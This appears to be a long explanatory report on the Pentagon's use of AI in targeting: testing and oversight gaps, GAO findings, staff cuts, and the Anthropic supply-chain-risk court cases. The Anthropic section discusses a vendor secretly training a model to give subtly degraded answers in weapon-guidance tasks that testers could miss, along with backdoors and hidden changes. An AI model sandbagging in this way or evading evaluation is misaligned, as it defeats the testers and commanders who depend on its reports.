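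Authenticating a target means confirming that the information about it is genuine and still true. Better software can't make some of that work much faster. A model can write a target file in seconds, but getting a new picture of the building still means waiting for a satellite to pass over it or a drone to fly there. As software speeds up target production, authentication takes up a larger share of the total time, so a commander in a hurry has more to gain from skipping it.

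People may be in short supply, as well as pictures. Cory Simpson, a former legal adviser to US Special Operations Command, told Lyngaas that AI is "exponentially increasing" the speed at which commanders and their staffs must work through decisions. He expects the need for legal experts to grow at every stage, from buying a weapon to firing it. Kurilla, Cooper's predecessor at Central Command, has said that more data and more potential targets created a need for more people to review them. Yet by May, Central Command's civilian-harm team was down to one person.

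### Can AI give people more time to judge?

Defenders of AI in targeting can reply that if it saves an officer from searching nine systems for a building's history, the officer can spend that time thinking about the building. Kurilla said the pace of operations in Afghanistan depended partly on how quickly the military could gather and analyse data to find targets. He said AI now takes hundreds of thousands of data points and presents them "in a more coherent fashion".

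AI could give analysts much more time for analysis. If Project Maven's founding director was right that analysts once spent 97% of their time gathering data, they had about 22 minutes of a 12-hour shift left for analysis. If AI cut the gathering to half the shift, they would have six hours, nearly 17 times as much.

AI leaves more time to judge each target only if the number of targets stays about the same. If commanders used AI's speed to process 50 times as many, the gain one anonymous official claimed for Maven, each target would get about a third of the analysis it got before. Lawfare argues that because AI lets one operator engage more targets, bad data can also cause more bad strikes, and faster. Commanders and the civilians above them therefore decide whether AI leaves more time for judgment, and in the first days of the war with Iran they wanted to hit a large number of targets.

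Defenders can also point out that people make terrible mistakes without AI. In August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Analysts had watched the driver's car on live video for hours and still mistook him for a terrorist. Corn told Lyngaas that AI is only as good as its data, "no different than humans". A staff working without AI from the same outdated file on Minab could have bombed the same school.

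In Pentagon data from 2024, human analysts identified objects correctly 84% of the time, compared with roughly 60% for Maven, which fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility, Air Force Times reports. Even the analysts were wrong about one time in six, which is a lot if they are choosing what to bomb. The software may have improved since then, and the data cover recognising objects, not whether anyone would notice that a file is out of date.

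That second task may suit software well. A source told Bloomberg that after the Minab strike became public, Palantir built tools to recheck the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies that human reviewers had missed. A program that compares every building on a target list with this month's satellite image could prevent another strike like Minab. It could also lead to the same mistake if staff treat the absence of a warning as proof that somebody has checked. To guard against this, the program could show the reviewer the date of each image and which checks it didn't run, and the target could stay off the list until a person has filled the gaps.

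## How the Pentagon tests and oversees its AI projects

Officials said some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, which Palantir says the system isn't designed to do. A realistic trial before the war might have exposed that misunderstanding. For example, testers could have slipped a few outdated files among the targets and checked whether anyone noticed.

### Four stages of testing

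Directive 3000.09, as quoted in The Cipher Brief, requires "realistic system developmental and operational test and evaluation" for weapons. The Pentagon's 2020 principle of reliability applies to all its AI. Each system should have "explicit, well-defined uses" and be tested within those uses throughout its time in service, according to the Department of Defense's *Memo Outlines DOD Plans for Ethical Artificial Intelligence*.

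Taken together, these rules imply four stages. For software that looks for mobile missile launchers in satellite images, they might go like this:

1. Developmental tests: engineers run the software on images it has never seen, for which they know the right answers. They count the launchers it misses and the trucks it wrongly flags, then repeat the test with snow, cloud and camouflage.
2. Operational tests: ordinary analysts use the software in an exercise, against an opposing team that moves its launchers and sets out decoys. This measures how well the people and the software work together.
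3. Approval for a stated use: an official decides whether the results are good enough for a particular job. The official might approve the software for clear daytime images when an analyst checks every flag, but not for winter or for proposing strikes.
4. Monitoring after fielding: staff keep comparing a sample of the software's results with the truth, because the enemy may repaint its launchers or the military may change its satellites. If accuracy falls too far, they restrict the software or switch it off.

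A system can pass one stage of testing and fail the next. For example, a detector that does well in the laboratory could be useless in a headquarters if analysts learn to ignore it because of its false alarms.

### Testing a model that keeps changing

An artillery shell that passes its trials this year will be much the same next year, so the results stay valid for a long time. Kane and Chaudhry call relying on such lasting results "test now, deploy forever" and argue that generative models have made this approach obsolete. A vendor may replace its model after a few months, and the new version can be better at most tasks but worse at one that matters. Hegseth's deadline of 30 days from public release leaves little time to test for this.

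Confirming that a model rarely makes serious errors takes many test cases. If it makes none in *n* independent cases that resemble real use, testers can be 95% confident that its true rate of serious errors is below about 3 ÷ *n*. The last column below assumes that an expert needs 30 minutes to establish the right answer to each case.

| Error rate to rule out | Error-free cases needed | Expert time |
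|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | About 30 | 15 hours |
| 1 in 100 | About 300 | 150 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | 1,500 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | 15,000 hours |

One serious error during the trial would raise the number of cases required from 3,000 to about 4,700. The 1,500 hours of work would take nine people about a month full-time, and would cover only one use of one model.

Testers don't have to repeat most of that work for every version, though, because they can keep the cases and answers and run the next model through them, perhaps within a day. They have to keep the cases secret, since a model trained on them would score too well, and the cases go out of date as the enemy changes its methods. Operational tests are harder to speed up because they depend on how people react to the new version. So the Pentagon could plausibly repeat developmental tests within 30 days if it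 had already built a library of cases, but it could hardly fit in a full operational test as well.

The Pentagon's testing rules already needed updating for ordinary weapons. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared them with the methods of leading technology companies. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Calls on DOW to Modernize Weapon System Testing Policies* lists four practices that the rules left out:

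- involving testers early
- testing in repeated rounds
- using "digital twins and threads" (a digital twin is a virtual copy of a physical system)
- collecting users' feedback throughout

GAO made 13 recommendations. The Pentagon accepted seven in full and five in part, and rejected one. According to GAO, the recommendation to give testers a say in plans for buying weapons was still open in March 2026, although Michael's office planned to revise the policies.

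Kane and Chaudhry see the same gap in AI policy. NSPM-11, Trump's June memorandum, made "assurance" one of its four pillars, meaning that AI should be reliable, controllable and lawful. But they point out that the memorandum named no office to do this work and directed no money to it. They add that the Pentagon went from one frontier AI vendor to eight on its most highly classified networks without a matching increase in evaluation staff or infrastructure.

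### The survey of ten projects

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on October 14, 2026, is a rare account of how Pentagon teams handle these questions. The auditors surveyed ten parts of the department, including each of the armed services, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command, about one AI project each. The Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, and officials thought the true number was probably higher.

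Some of the ten projects are meant to support troops in combat. Argumenty i Fakty, a Russian newspaper, describes Army sensors that would spot enemy drones from the planned XM30 fighting vehicle, and a Special Operations Command system that would let drones from different makers work together. The Marine Corps was testing a network of AI agents to help small units make decisions when they lose contact with headquarters.

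KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* and EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) give the main results:

| Subject | Answers from the ten projects |
|---|---|
| Risks in operational use | Six had identified some, four had not |
| Requirements aligned with the responsible AI tenets | Four said theirs were not |
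| Continuous monitoring after deployment | Seven expected it, three didn't know |

The six projects with known risks are arguably the least worrying, because any system that identifies targets carries risks, and a team that has found them can do something about them. The other four projects may have safe systems, or their teams may not have looked hard enough for risks. Some of the projects were also at an early stage.

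The tenets are six priorities that Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks set out in a May 2021 memo: governance, troops' trust in AI, managing risk throughout a product's life, building responsible AI into requirements, cooperation with outside partners, and a trained workforce. Tradewind AI's *Responsible AI* specifies that the trust tenet calls for a testing framework with real-time monitoring, measures of an algorithm's confidence and feedback from users. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the memo is "not a department instruction", so a project that ignores the tenets doesn't necessarily break a binding rule.

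The answer about requirements still matters for testing because testers check a system against its requirements, the written list of what it must do. If nobody wrote down that a targeting tool must show how confident it is, testers may never check whether it does. Such a gap wouldn't show that any of the four systems is dangerous or unlawful.

The uncertainty about monitoring is probably the most serious finding. A system can get worse after deployment when the enemy changes or a new version is installed, and a team that doesn't know whether anyone will monitor its system can't promise that someone will notice.

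Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) highlights two practical complaints from the survey. The Marine Corps said the Pentagon's responsible AI tools weren't available on classified networks, where many of the riskiest uses presumably are. The Air Force said companies' proprietary models revealed too little about their data or algorithms, so testers can't easily tell whether a model was trained on the material they plan to test it on.

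The sample covers fewer than 3% of the reported uses, and GAO warns that the results may not apply to the rest. Officials were also describing their own projects, which gave them some reason to be generous. They answered between June 12 and August 14, 2025, months before Hegseth's January strategy, so the survey can't show whether the push for speed weakened oversight. The project summaries run to March 2026. On the positive side, nine of the ten organisations had set up oversight bodies or begun to do so.

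### Three people for ten posts

The Responsible AI Division, part of the chief digital and AI office, is supposed to help these teams. The Pentagon authorised ten posts for it in 2023, including one for an AI ethicist, but had filled only three by February 2026. Officials told the auditors that they were unlikely to hire more people while the office reorganised. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI were still incomplete in April.

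A working council with members from across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, such as writing guidance on generative AI. Officials from four parts of the department said they had run into problems during the gap that more collaboration could have eased. Their accounts weaken an argument Hegseth might make, that the department doesn't need a committee it can manage without for months. In his January speech, he called "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years" unacceptable.

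The division also shares his aim of getting AI into use faster. Its chief, Matthew Johnson, put the slogan "Build Trust, Drive Adoption, Field First" on a slide in a 2025 presentation (Johnson, 2025). He reasoned that troops will adopt a system more readily if they trust it to do what it should. Owen Daniels of Georgetown's CSET similarly told Military Times that responsible AI should be considered the same as "operationally effective AI".

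GAO recommended that the AI office give the council a charter setting out its members' duties and how often it meets, and that the office address the division's staffing needs. The staffing recommendation doesn't specify how many people to hire. The Pentagon agreed to both recommendations by email but had carried out neither by October 22, KJZZ reported. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* (2026) adds that the auditors also asked Congress to consider ordering the Pentagon to act on older recommendations. Those would require it to define who is responsible for collaboration on AI and to name someone to identify its AI workforce by a set date.

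The services and agencies run their own projects, so filling all ten posts would not by itself produce test results. The division can offer tools and advice, but independent testers are usually needed to find faults that a project's own team has missed or played down.

### Cuts to the independent testing office

Since the 1980s, an independent Pentagon office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, has overseen realistic trials of major weapons and reported on whether they work. On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to drop every function that was redundant or not required by law, and to cut its civilian staff.

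Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the Pentagon's operational testing office from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, left it one senior executive and ended its contractor support within seven days, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The starting figure is uncertain. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) includes a table whose posts add up to 89 before the cut, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. The table may leave out two directorates that Hegseth's reorganisation abolished, one of which handled emerging technologies.

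Hegseth's memo projected savings of $300 million a year and said the changes would improve the "lethality, readiness, and efficiency" of the armed forces. He gave a broader reason that November, when he overhauled how the Pentagon buys weapons: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." That means accepting more failed or flawed purchases so that troops have the equipment they need when they face an enemy. This may be a good trade for a cheap drone, but if a flaw appears only in combat, accepting more acquisition risk also increases operational risk.

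The office oversaw 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 and 173 in 2025. The cuts don't explain the whole drop, since some programmes had finished their tests and the Pentagon had cancelled or merged others. Even with the shorter list, each civilian post now covers nearly four programmes, compared with two or three before, depending on which starting figure is right. (These averages leave out military staff.)

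Staff told GAO's auditors that they had taken on more programmes or programmes outside their expertise, and that this raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with "undocumented operational shortfalls". Their lack of expertise in electronic warfare could matter for autonomous drones, which often have to operate despite jamming. The auditors also found that the reorganisation had streamlined some of the office's processes, and did not identify any weapon that had reached troops with a hidden fault because of the cuts.

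Congress has written some requirements for operational and live-fire tests into law, so Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board can't waive them. But the testing office's staff fear that the armed services could avoid the required tests by using the "middle tier of acquisition", a fast track that skips some of the usual steps in buying a weapon. In February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 programmes on that track, although it had received $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to expand its oversight of them.

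The office mainly oversees weapon programmes, so most uses of frontier models probably fall outside its work. The cuts therefore matter most for autonomous weapons. The quality of testing for decision-support tools depends more on the organisation that adopts them.

### Fewer people to investigate civilian harm

Hegseth's roughly 90% cut to the teams that protect civilians also weakened oversight. He has often argued that restrictive rules of engagement make troops less lethal, which is probably the closest thing to a public reason for the cut.

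These teams produce some of the best evidence on whether targeting software works. Suppose Maven helps a staff find a warehouse, and a strike destroys it. Drone video will show a successful strike even if the building held grain rather than missiles. An investigator who speaks to witnesses, checks local records and looks at older images can find the mistake, and developers can then add the case to the next round of tests. By May, Central Command had investigated only the Minab strike, so it couldn't estimate how often its targeting process mistakes a civilian building for a military one.

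### Approving a model for one job at a time

In The Cipher Brief, the former chief AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency argues that the Pentagon should approve models for specific uses rather than certify them as "safe for government" in general. Vendors and the Pentagon would design the tests together and score a model's accuracy under the conditions of a particular mission. Directive 3000.09 would be the baseline, so the Pentagon wouldn't need a new standard. He argues that a more accurate model is also safer, so safety doesn't have to come at the expense of performance.

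Under this approach, the Pentagon might approve a model to summarise intercepted radio messages in Persian for an analyst who can read the originals. The approval would not cover Chinese messages or use by an officer who can't check the summary. These limits are more useful to a commander than a general statement that the model is reliable, because the commander can tell from them when to stop relying on the model.

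The main difficulty is the number of approvals, since nobody could run a separate trial for each of the 100,000 or more custom agents on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon would have to group similar uses and reserve the strictest tests for those that could get people killed. It would also have to prevent unapproved uses, since users can ask about a target in the same chat window they use to draft a memo. If vendors help design the tests, someone else should choose the test cases so that a company can't train its model to pass them.

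### Finding faults in the field

Supporters of faster fielding can argue that real users would find some faults within days that testers miss during a long certification. In September, Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, was discussing how to get AI to troops faster, not only testing, when he said that the way the department has always done things is "the most risky course of action", according to MeriTalk's *DOD’s AI Push Faces Data, Technology, and Policy Barriers*.

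The arithmetic partly supports this argument. Suppose 500 analysts each ask a model 20 questions a day, for a total of 10,000. A fault that affects one answer in 10,000 would appear about once a day, but would have only a 26% chance of appearing in a trial with 3,000 cases. Someone also has to recognise the fault, however. If users check one answer in 100 against the original documents, they would take about 100 days on average to catch it, and by then about 100 faulty answers would have gone out.

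Field trials also expose problems that laboratory tests are unlikely to include, such as a tired night shift or a poor data link. GAO's advice to test in repeated rounds and keep collecting users' feedback supports this approach. Kane and Chaudhry oppose the 30-day deadline but still want rapid rounds of improvement in "near-operational settings".

The military can do this without experimenting on real targets, as the 18th Airborne Corps did in its Maven exercises. A headquarters could also run a new model alongside its existing process for a few weeks and compare the results before anyone acts on the model's output. That would sometimes take longer than 30 days, but it would give the Pentagon much of what it wants from field trials while mistakes are still harmless.

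## Who may limit how the military uses a model: the Anthropic cases

The Pentagon responded to Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons by trying to exclude the company from defence work. In August 2026 a federal judge in California held that the government had broken the law, but in September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel measure under a different statute.

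### From contract talks to an ultimatum

The Pentagon began insisting on "all lawful uses" in September 2025, according to an Anthropic court petition summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Amodei and Michael emailed each other from December 4 until March 4, and Judge Lin, who later heard the California case, found that their emails stayed respectful.

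The two sides argued more sharply in public. In January Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI within democracies, and in February he gave a newspaper interview on the same subject. Reporters quoted Hegseth as saying the Pentagon wouldn't "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars".

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, was also there, and the government hasn't disputed her account of the meeting. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He said nothing about the models being unsafe or insecure. But he said other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon.

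He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. Or he might instead use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the company's limits.

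It is hard to see how both threats could rest on an assessment of Claude's security, since the model would have to be both too risky to keep and too important to lose. They make more sense as pressure on Anthropic to sign. Amodei publicly refused on February 26, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

### The orders of February 27 and the paperwork

In a social media post at 3:47 p.m. on February 27, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate the company a supply chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

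Read literally, Hegseth's order would have stopped a company that sells boots to the Army from using Claude to do its accounts. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed this. Still, the posts led eight agencies besides the Pentagon to issue orders to stop using Anthropic's products, most of them within hours. More than 100 business customers also told the company they were worried about working with it. Anthropic estimated that the measures would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 if they stood.

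The formal justification came after the posts. Michael approved a four-page memo dated Monday, March 2, the next working day. Hegseth made his formal determination on March 3, and Anthropic received notices under two statutes the day after. On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer told all parts of the department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

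Michael was still negotiating. On the morning of March 4, he emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Michael's memo

Lin found that Michael's memo contained the government's entire rationale for the designation. Michael argued that a manageable business negotiation had turned into an unacceptable threat because Anthropic had:

- insisted on terms that would constrain the Pentagon more than the law does
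- asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain"
- used the talks for its own publicity and grown "increasingly hostile" in the press
- questioned, during active military operations, a use of Claude that its existing terms clearly permitted

He also warned of technical dangers, including a shutdown in the middle of an operation and the possibility that the model could "drift", or get worse, as the company introduced new data. He said the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party", perhaps with hidden biases or backdoors.

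The complaint about contract terms describes a real disagreement, but the Pentagon could have ended it by buying from someone else. The complaint about the press is the weakest on security grounds, because criticising a customer in newspapers doesn't make a supplier more likely to sabotage its product. That complaint also gave Anthropic some of its best evidence that the government was punishing it for speaking.

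Michael, who ran research and engineering, wrote the risk assessment, although Pentagon rules for one of the two statutes call for one by the under secretary for intelligence. He told the court that his office had taken over such assessments for AI after a reorganisation in 2025. He had also argued with Anthropic for three months in the negotiations, which left him poorly placed to judge whether the company was hostile, though his staff may well have known more about Claude than the intelligence office did.

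### The question about Venezuela

Michael's complaint about questioning an operation stems from an Anthropic executive asking a software supplier about a mission. *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), from the conservative news site RedState, reports that Anthropic put press articles into the court record that identify the mission as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro.

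If a supplier asks questions after a secret raid, a commander may reasonably wonder whether the software will be available for the next one. RedState reports that defence officials later questioned whether they could depend on Claude during operations.

But there is very little evidence about what the executive meant. Lin noted that the record doesn't show whether the concern was about Claude's ability to do the task, law or morality, or something else. Michael identified no step that Anthropic took to stop the use. Before Hegseth and Trump acted, Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the use. Officials should have given that answer considerable weight unless they thought he was lying, and nothing in Lin's account suggests that they thought so.

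### What a vendor can do to a model

Whether Anthropic could interfere with an operation depends on how the Pentagon gets its models. Lin based her account on sworn statements from two Anthropic executives, which the government didn't rebut:

1. Anthropic trains a new version of Claude. At this stage it can influence anything the model does, including which requests it refuses.
2. It hands the model to the Pentagon or to one of the Pentagon's main contractors.
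3. Cloud companies and the Pentagon test the model, and the Pentagon decides whether to deploy it. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests.
4. The Pentagon uses the model, which doesn't change by itself and which Anthropic can no longer alter or shut down.
5. If Anthropic wants to change something, it has to train a replacement, which then goes through the same tests.

Michael's warnings about shutdowns and drift were therefore wrong for models already in use. On March 17 he told the court that Anthropic's leaders were "reasonably likely" to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk from updates. By the summer, government lawyers said their real fear was that Anthropic might secretly change a future version "in advance" to reflect its own moral and policy judgments.

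This fear is more reasonable. If Anthropic trained the next Claude to give slightly worse answers whenever someone asked it to help guide an autonomous weapon, testers could miss the poor answers because they would appear only in unusual situations, though they would probably notice an outright refusal. The Pentagon could keep the old version, but after a year or so it would be much weaker than the models the Pentagon's rivals might have.

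But any other developer could do the same thing, so the government argued instead that it didn't trust Anthropic. It had audited the Anthropic technology it already used, looking for malicious or unintended changes, and its lawyers didn't claim that the audit had found any.

In April, the appeals court in Washington asked both sides to explain whether and how Anthropic could affect its models "before or after" delivery, according to the law firm Jones Walker. In September, the majority based its ruling on what Anthropic does before delivery. Because Anthropic deliberately designs and trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, the majority considered it a "certainty", not just a risk, that the company would manipulate the model, RedState reports.

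The two courts largely agree about the technology, since nobody disputes that Anthropic shapes its models in training. But the restrictions under negotiation were purely contractual. The majority treated Anthropic's ability to build restrictions into its models as a risk, although Lin's account includes no case of Claude Gov refusing a military task.

### Two statutes

Anthropic filed both cases on March 9. It had to go to two courts because a company excluded under the newer statute can petition the appeals court in Washington directly, within 60 days of the notice (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). In California, it challenged the use of the older statute and the orders of February 27.

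On March 26, Lin temporarily blocked the measures before her. On April 8, the Washington judges refused to suspend the other designation while they considered it. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering in how the Pentagon gets AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The Pentagon could therefore keep removing Claude through the spring and summer, even though Lin had ruled against it in California.

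| | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Date of ruling | August 27 | September 25 |
| Judges | Lin | Katsas and Rao, with Henderson dissenting |
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, from a 2011 defence act | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, from a 2018 supply chain act |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add functions "or otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add functions, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" a product |
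| Is a bad motive necessary? | Yes | No |
| Did the government retaliate for speech? | Yes | No |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Exclusion upheld |

Lin held that § 3252 is aimed at covert acts such as hacking and planting malicious code. In its 2012 instructions for the law, the Pentagon described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". A company that openly argues over a contract and offers to help its customer find another supplier doesn't fit that description.

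In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao had "no quarrel" with the California conclusions and "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic had noble intentions, according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. But they held that § 4713 concerns what a supplier does to its product, regardless of motive. On their reading, "manipulate" can simply mean to arrange, operate or control something.

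Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson disagreed. She read "or otherwise manipulate" in light of the words before it, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and concluded that it covers only subversive or deceptive acts, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. (The Clearinghouse's summary wrongly says she argued that Anthropic met the definition.) At the hearing in May, she called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach", according to Whitford (2026), in *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*.

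Henderson's reading seems to fit the list of verbs better. If "manipulate" covers any deliberate influence on how a product works, Congress had little need to mention sabotage or malicious functions separately. The majority can reply that Congress chose "any person" where the older law has "an adversary", and that courts should assume the difference means something.

### Did the government punish speech or a refusal?

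The courts' statutory rulings can both stand because the statutes are worded differently, but their conclusions about free speech are harder to reconcile. The First Amendment prohibits the government from punishing a company for criticising it. Both courts agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected and that the government's actions hurt the company, so the remaining question was why the government acted.

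Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints the majority's answer. Anthropic had advocated limits on AI since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a $200 million contract in July 2025 and kept negotiating after Amodei's essay in January. The Pentagon acted only when the talks broke down. Katsas wrote that Hegseth's insults about "virtue-signaling" didn't change the majority's conclusion, because the post containing them was mainly about access to Claude and such rhetoric "seldom provides a sound basis" for judging whether an official acted lawfully.

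Lin interpreted the events of those months differently. While the two limits were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and nobody recorded a concern about supply chain risk. The threat of a designation came only after the argument became public, and Michael's memo expressly listed the company's conduct in the press as a reason. The government also said it would have worried about hidden changes to Claude whatever terms it got in the contract. Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic couldn't have avoided punishment just by signing.

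The ultimatum of February 24 is probably the Pentagon's best evidence. Two days before Amodei's public refusal, Hegseth told Anthropic what would happen if it refused his terms, and he then did roughly what he had said. That looks like a response to the refusal. But the Pentagon's years of tolerating Anthropic's general advocacy don't show that it would have reacted as harshly to a quiet refusal as to a public one.

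The courts differed partly because they applied different legal tests and were judging different government actions. In Washington, Anthropic had to prove that its speech caused the exclusion. In California, it had to show that its speech was a substantial motive, and the government then had to prove that it would have done the same anyway. Lin was also judging Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. These are much harder to explain as a contract dispute, because the Treasury had no military use for Claude.

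The courts also disagreed about whether Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before losing its eligibility for Pentagon work. Lin held that it should have, partly because Anthropic could have cleared up Michael's misunderstanding about access to deployed models. The majority in Washington thought a chance to respond afterwards was enough because the Pentagon had a legitimate need to act quickly. Anthropic pointed out that the Pentagon also wanted to keep using Claude for up to six months. That weakens the claim of urgency, although officials could reasonably have feared the effects of removing a model overnight from systems that relied on it.

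### Why not just stop buying Claude?

Anthropic's supporters argue that the Pentagon didn't need to call the company a risk, because it could have let the contract end and bought from a rival. Lin agreed that the Pentagon is free to choose its vendors. She found no sign that Hegseth had seriously considered a milder option. He said only that none was available, and his letters to Congress didn't discuss any.

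The Pentagon's best reply is that it also received Claude inside other companies' products, and ending its own contract with Anthropic wouldn't remove Claude from those products. Lin answered that Michael never mentioned this problem in his memo and that ordinary procurement rules already provide ways to deal with risky subcontractors. But according to National Law Review, the Washington majority accepted that Hegseth could prefer a "clean break" to a slow and expensive review of every system that used Claude. The majority also doubted that the label did much extra harm, noting that Anthropic's reported valuation had risen above $900 billion since the exclusion.

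The appeals court's docket lists only one outside brief for the Pentagon, filed by Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to the uncertainty created when a supplier the military depends on keeps control over lawful uses of its product. Katsas and Rao made a similar point at the May hearing. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), they suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the vendor were reason enough to act.

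That is a good reason not to depend on Anthropic but a weaker reason to consider it a threat, because other parts of the government kept seeking its help. In April, Amodei and White House officials discussed working together on Mythos, a newer Anthropic model with strong cybersecurity skills. Lin cites press reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Mythos.

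Many more outsiders supported Anthropic, including 149 former judges, several technology trade associations, Catholic theologians, the American Civil Liberties Union and the libertarian Cato Institute. The trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process.

The September ruling is broad enough to give them some reason to worry. National Law Review points out that a company that can cut off an online service when a customer doesn't pay could "deny" the government access to it, and that a developer that can send out updates could "manipulate" its application. On the majority's reading, both might count as supply chain risks. The Pentagon would still have to find that excluding them was necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. But the majority didn't require much proof of this from Hegseth,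 so these conditions may not do much to reassure a company that has displeased a defense secretary.

### Requests for another ruling

On October 13 Anthropic asked the Washington judges, or the full appeals court, to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", The Vanguard USA reports. It also objected that Hegseth had skipped the statute's notice procedures, that the ruling conflicted with the court's earlier decisions on due process, and that the majority had ignored plain evidence of retaliation. *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reports the company's warning that American firms now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

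The government opposed the rehearing request on November 18, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That argument is hard to reconcile with the court's remark in April that the petition raised "novel and difficult questions" on which there was little precedent.

By November 20, the full court hadn't decided whether to take the case. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that day that it probably would, based on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and they don't show how many similar requests the court turned down.

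The California case may also continue. The government appealed Lin's temporary order in April, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the Washington court ruled, which it now has. It isn't clear from public reports whether the government has appealed her August judgment. If a second appeals court agreed with Lin about retaliation, the Supreme Court would have a stronger reason to get involved.

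### What the Pentagon may do for now

Lin's ruling doesn't require the Pentagon to use Claude, and nobody in either case argued that it must. Under the September ruling, the Pentagon can also bar contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. Huamani reports that this doesn't exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government. Hegseth's wider order against all commercial dealings with the company has no legal basis.

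The boundary between Pentagon work and other work is unclear. The contract rule that National Law Review describes covers products used "as part of the performance of the contract". That clearly includes a targeting tool built on Claude, but it may or may not include the Claude-based payroll software a contractor uses to pay the engineers who built the tool. Some contractors may drop Anthropic entirely to be safe, which would give Hegseth part of what his unlawful order demanded.

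### Questions the courts didn't decide

Neither court decided whether Anthropic's limits were wise. Lin could rule for the company, and Katsas for the Pentagon, without deciding whether frontier models are reliable enough for autonomous weapons. The rulings also don't define which military uses of AI are lawful, although the Pentagon wants lawfulness to be the only limit in its contracts.

The position of other vendors is uncertain too. If training a model to refuse is manipulation under § 4713, then blocking requests with separate safety software, as OpenAI does, seems to be manipulation as well. OpenAI is safe for now mainly because the Pentagon accepted its terms. A future secretary who disliked those terms could cite the September ruling in the next negotiation.

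No court has considered Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act either. A company that loses a contract over its limits can still keep them. If the government could order the company to supply a model without those limits, the company would lose that choice and might have to retrain the model. Hegseth never carried out the threat, so it is unknown whether the law allows such an order.

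## Rules on autonomous weapons in Pentagon policy and in Congress

The courts left the Pentagon and Congress to decide how much of a strike the military may automate. The main rule on autonomous weapons is still the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, which Hegseth was due to have rewritten by now. Both chambers of Congress have drafted their own rules in the defence bill for fiscal year 2027, but the bill has stalled.

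### How a weapon gets approved

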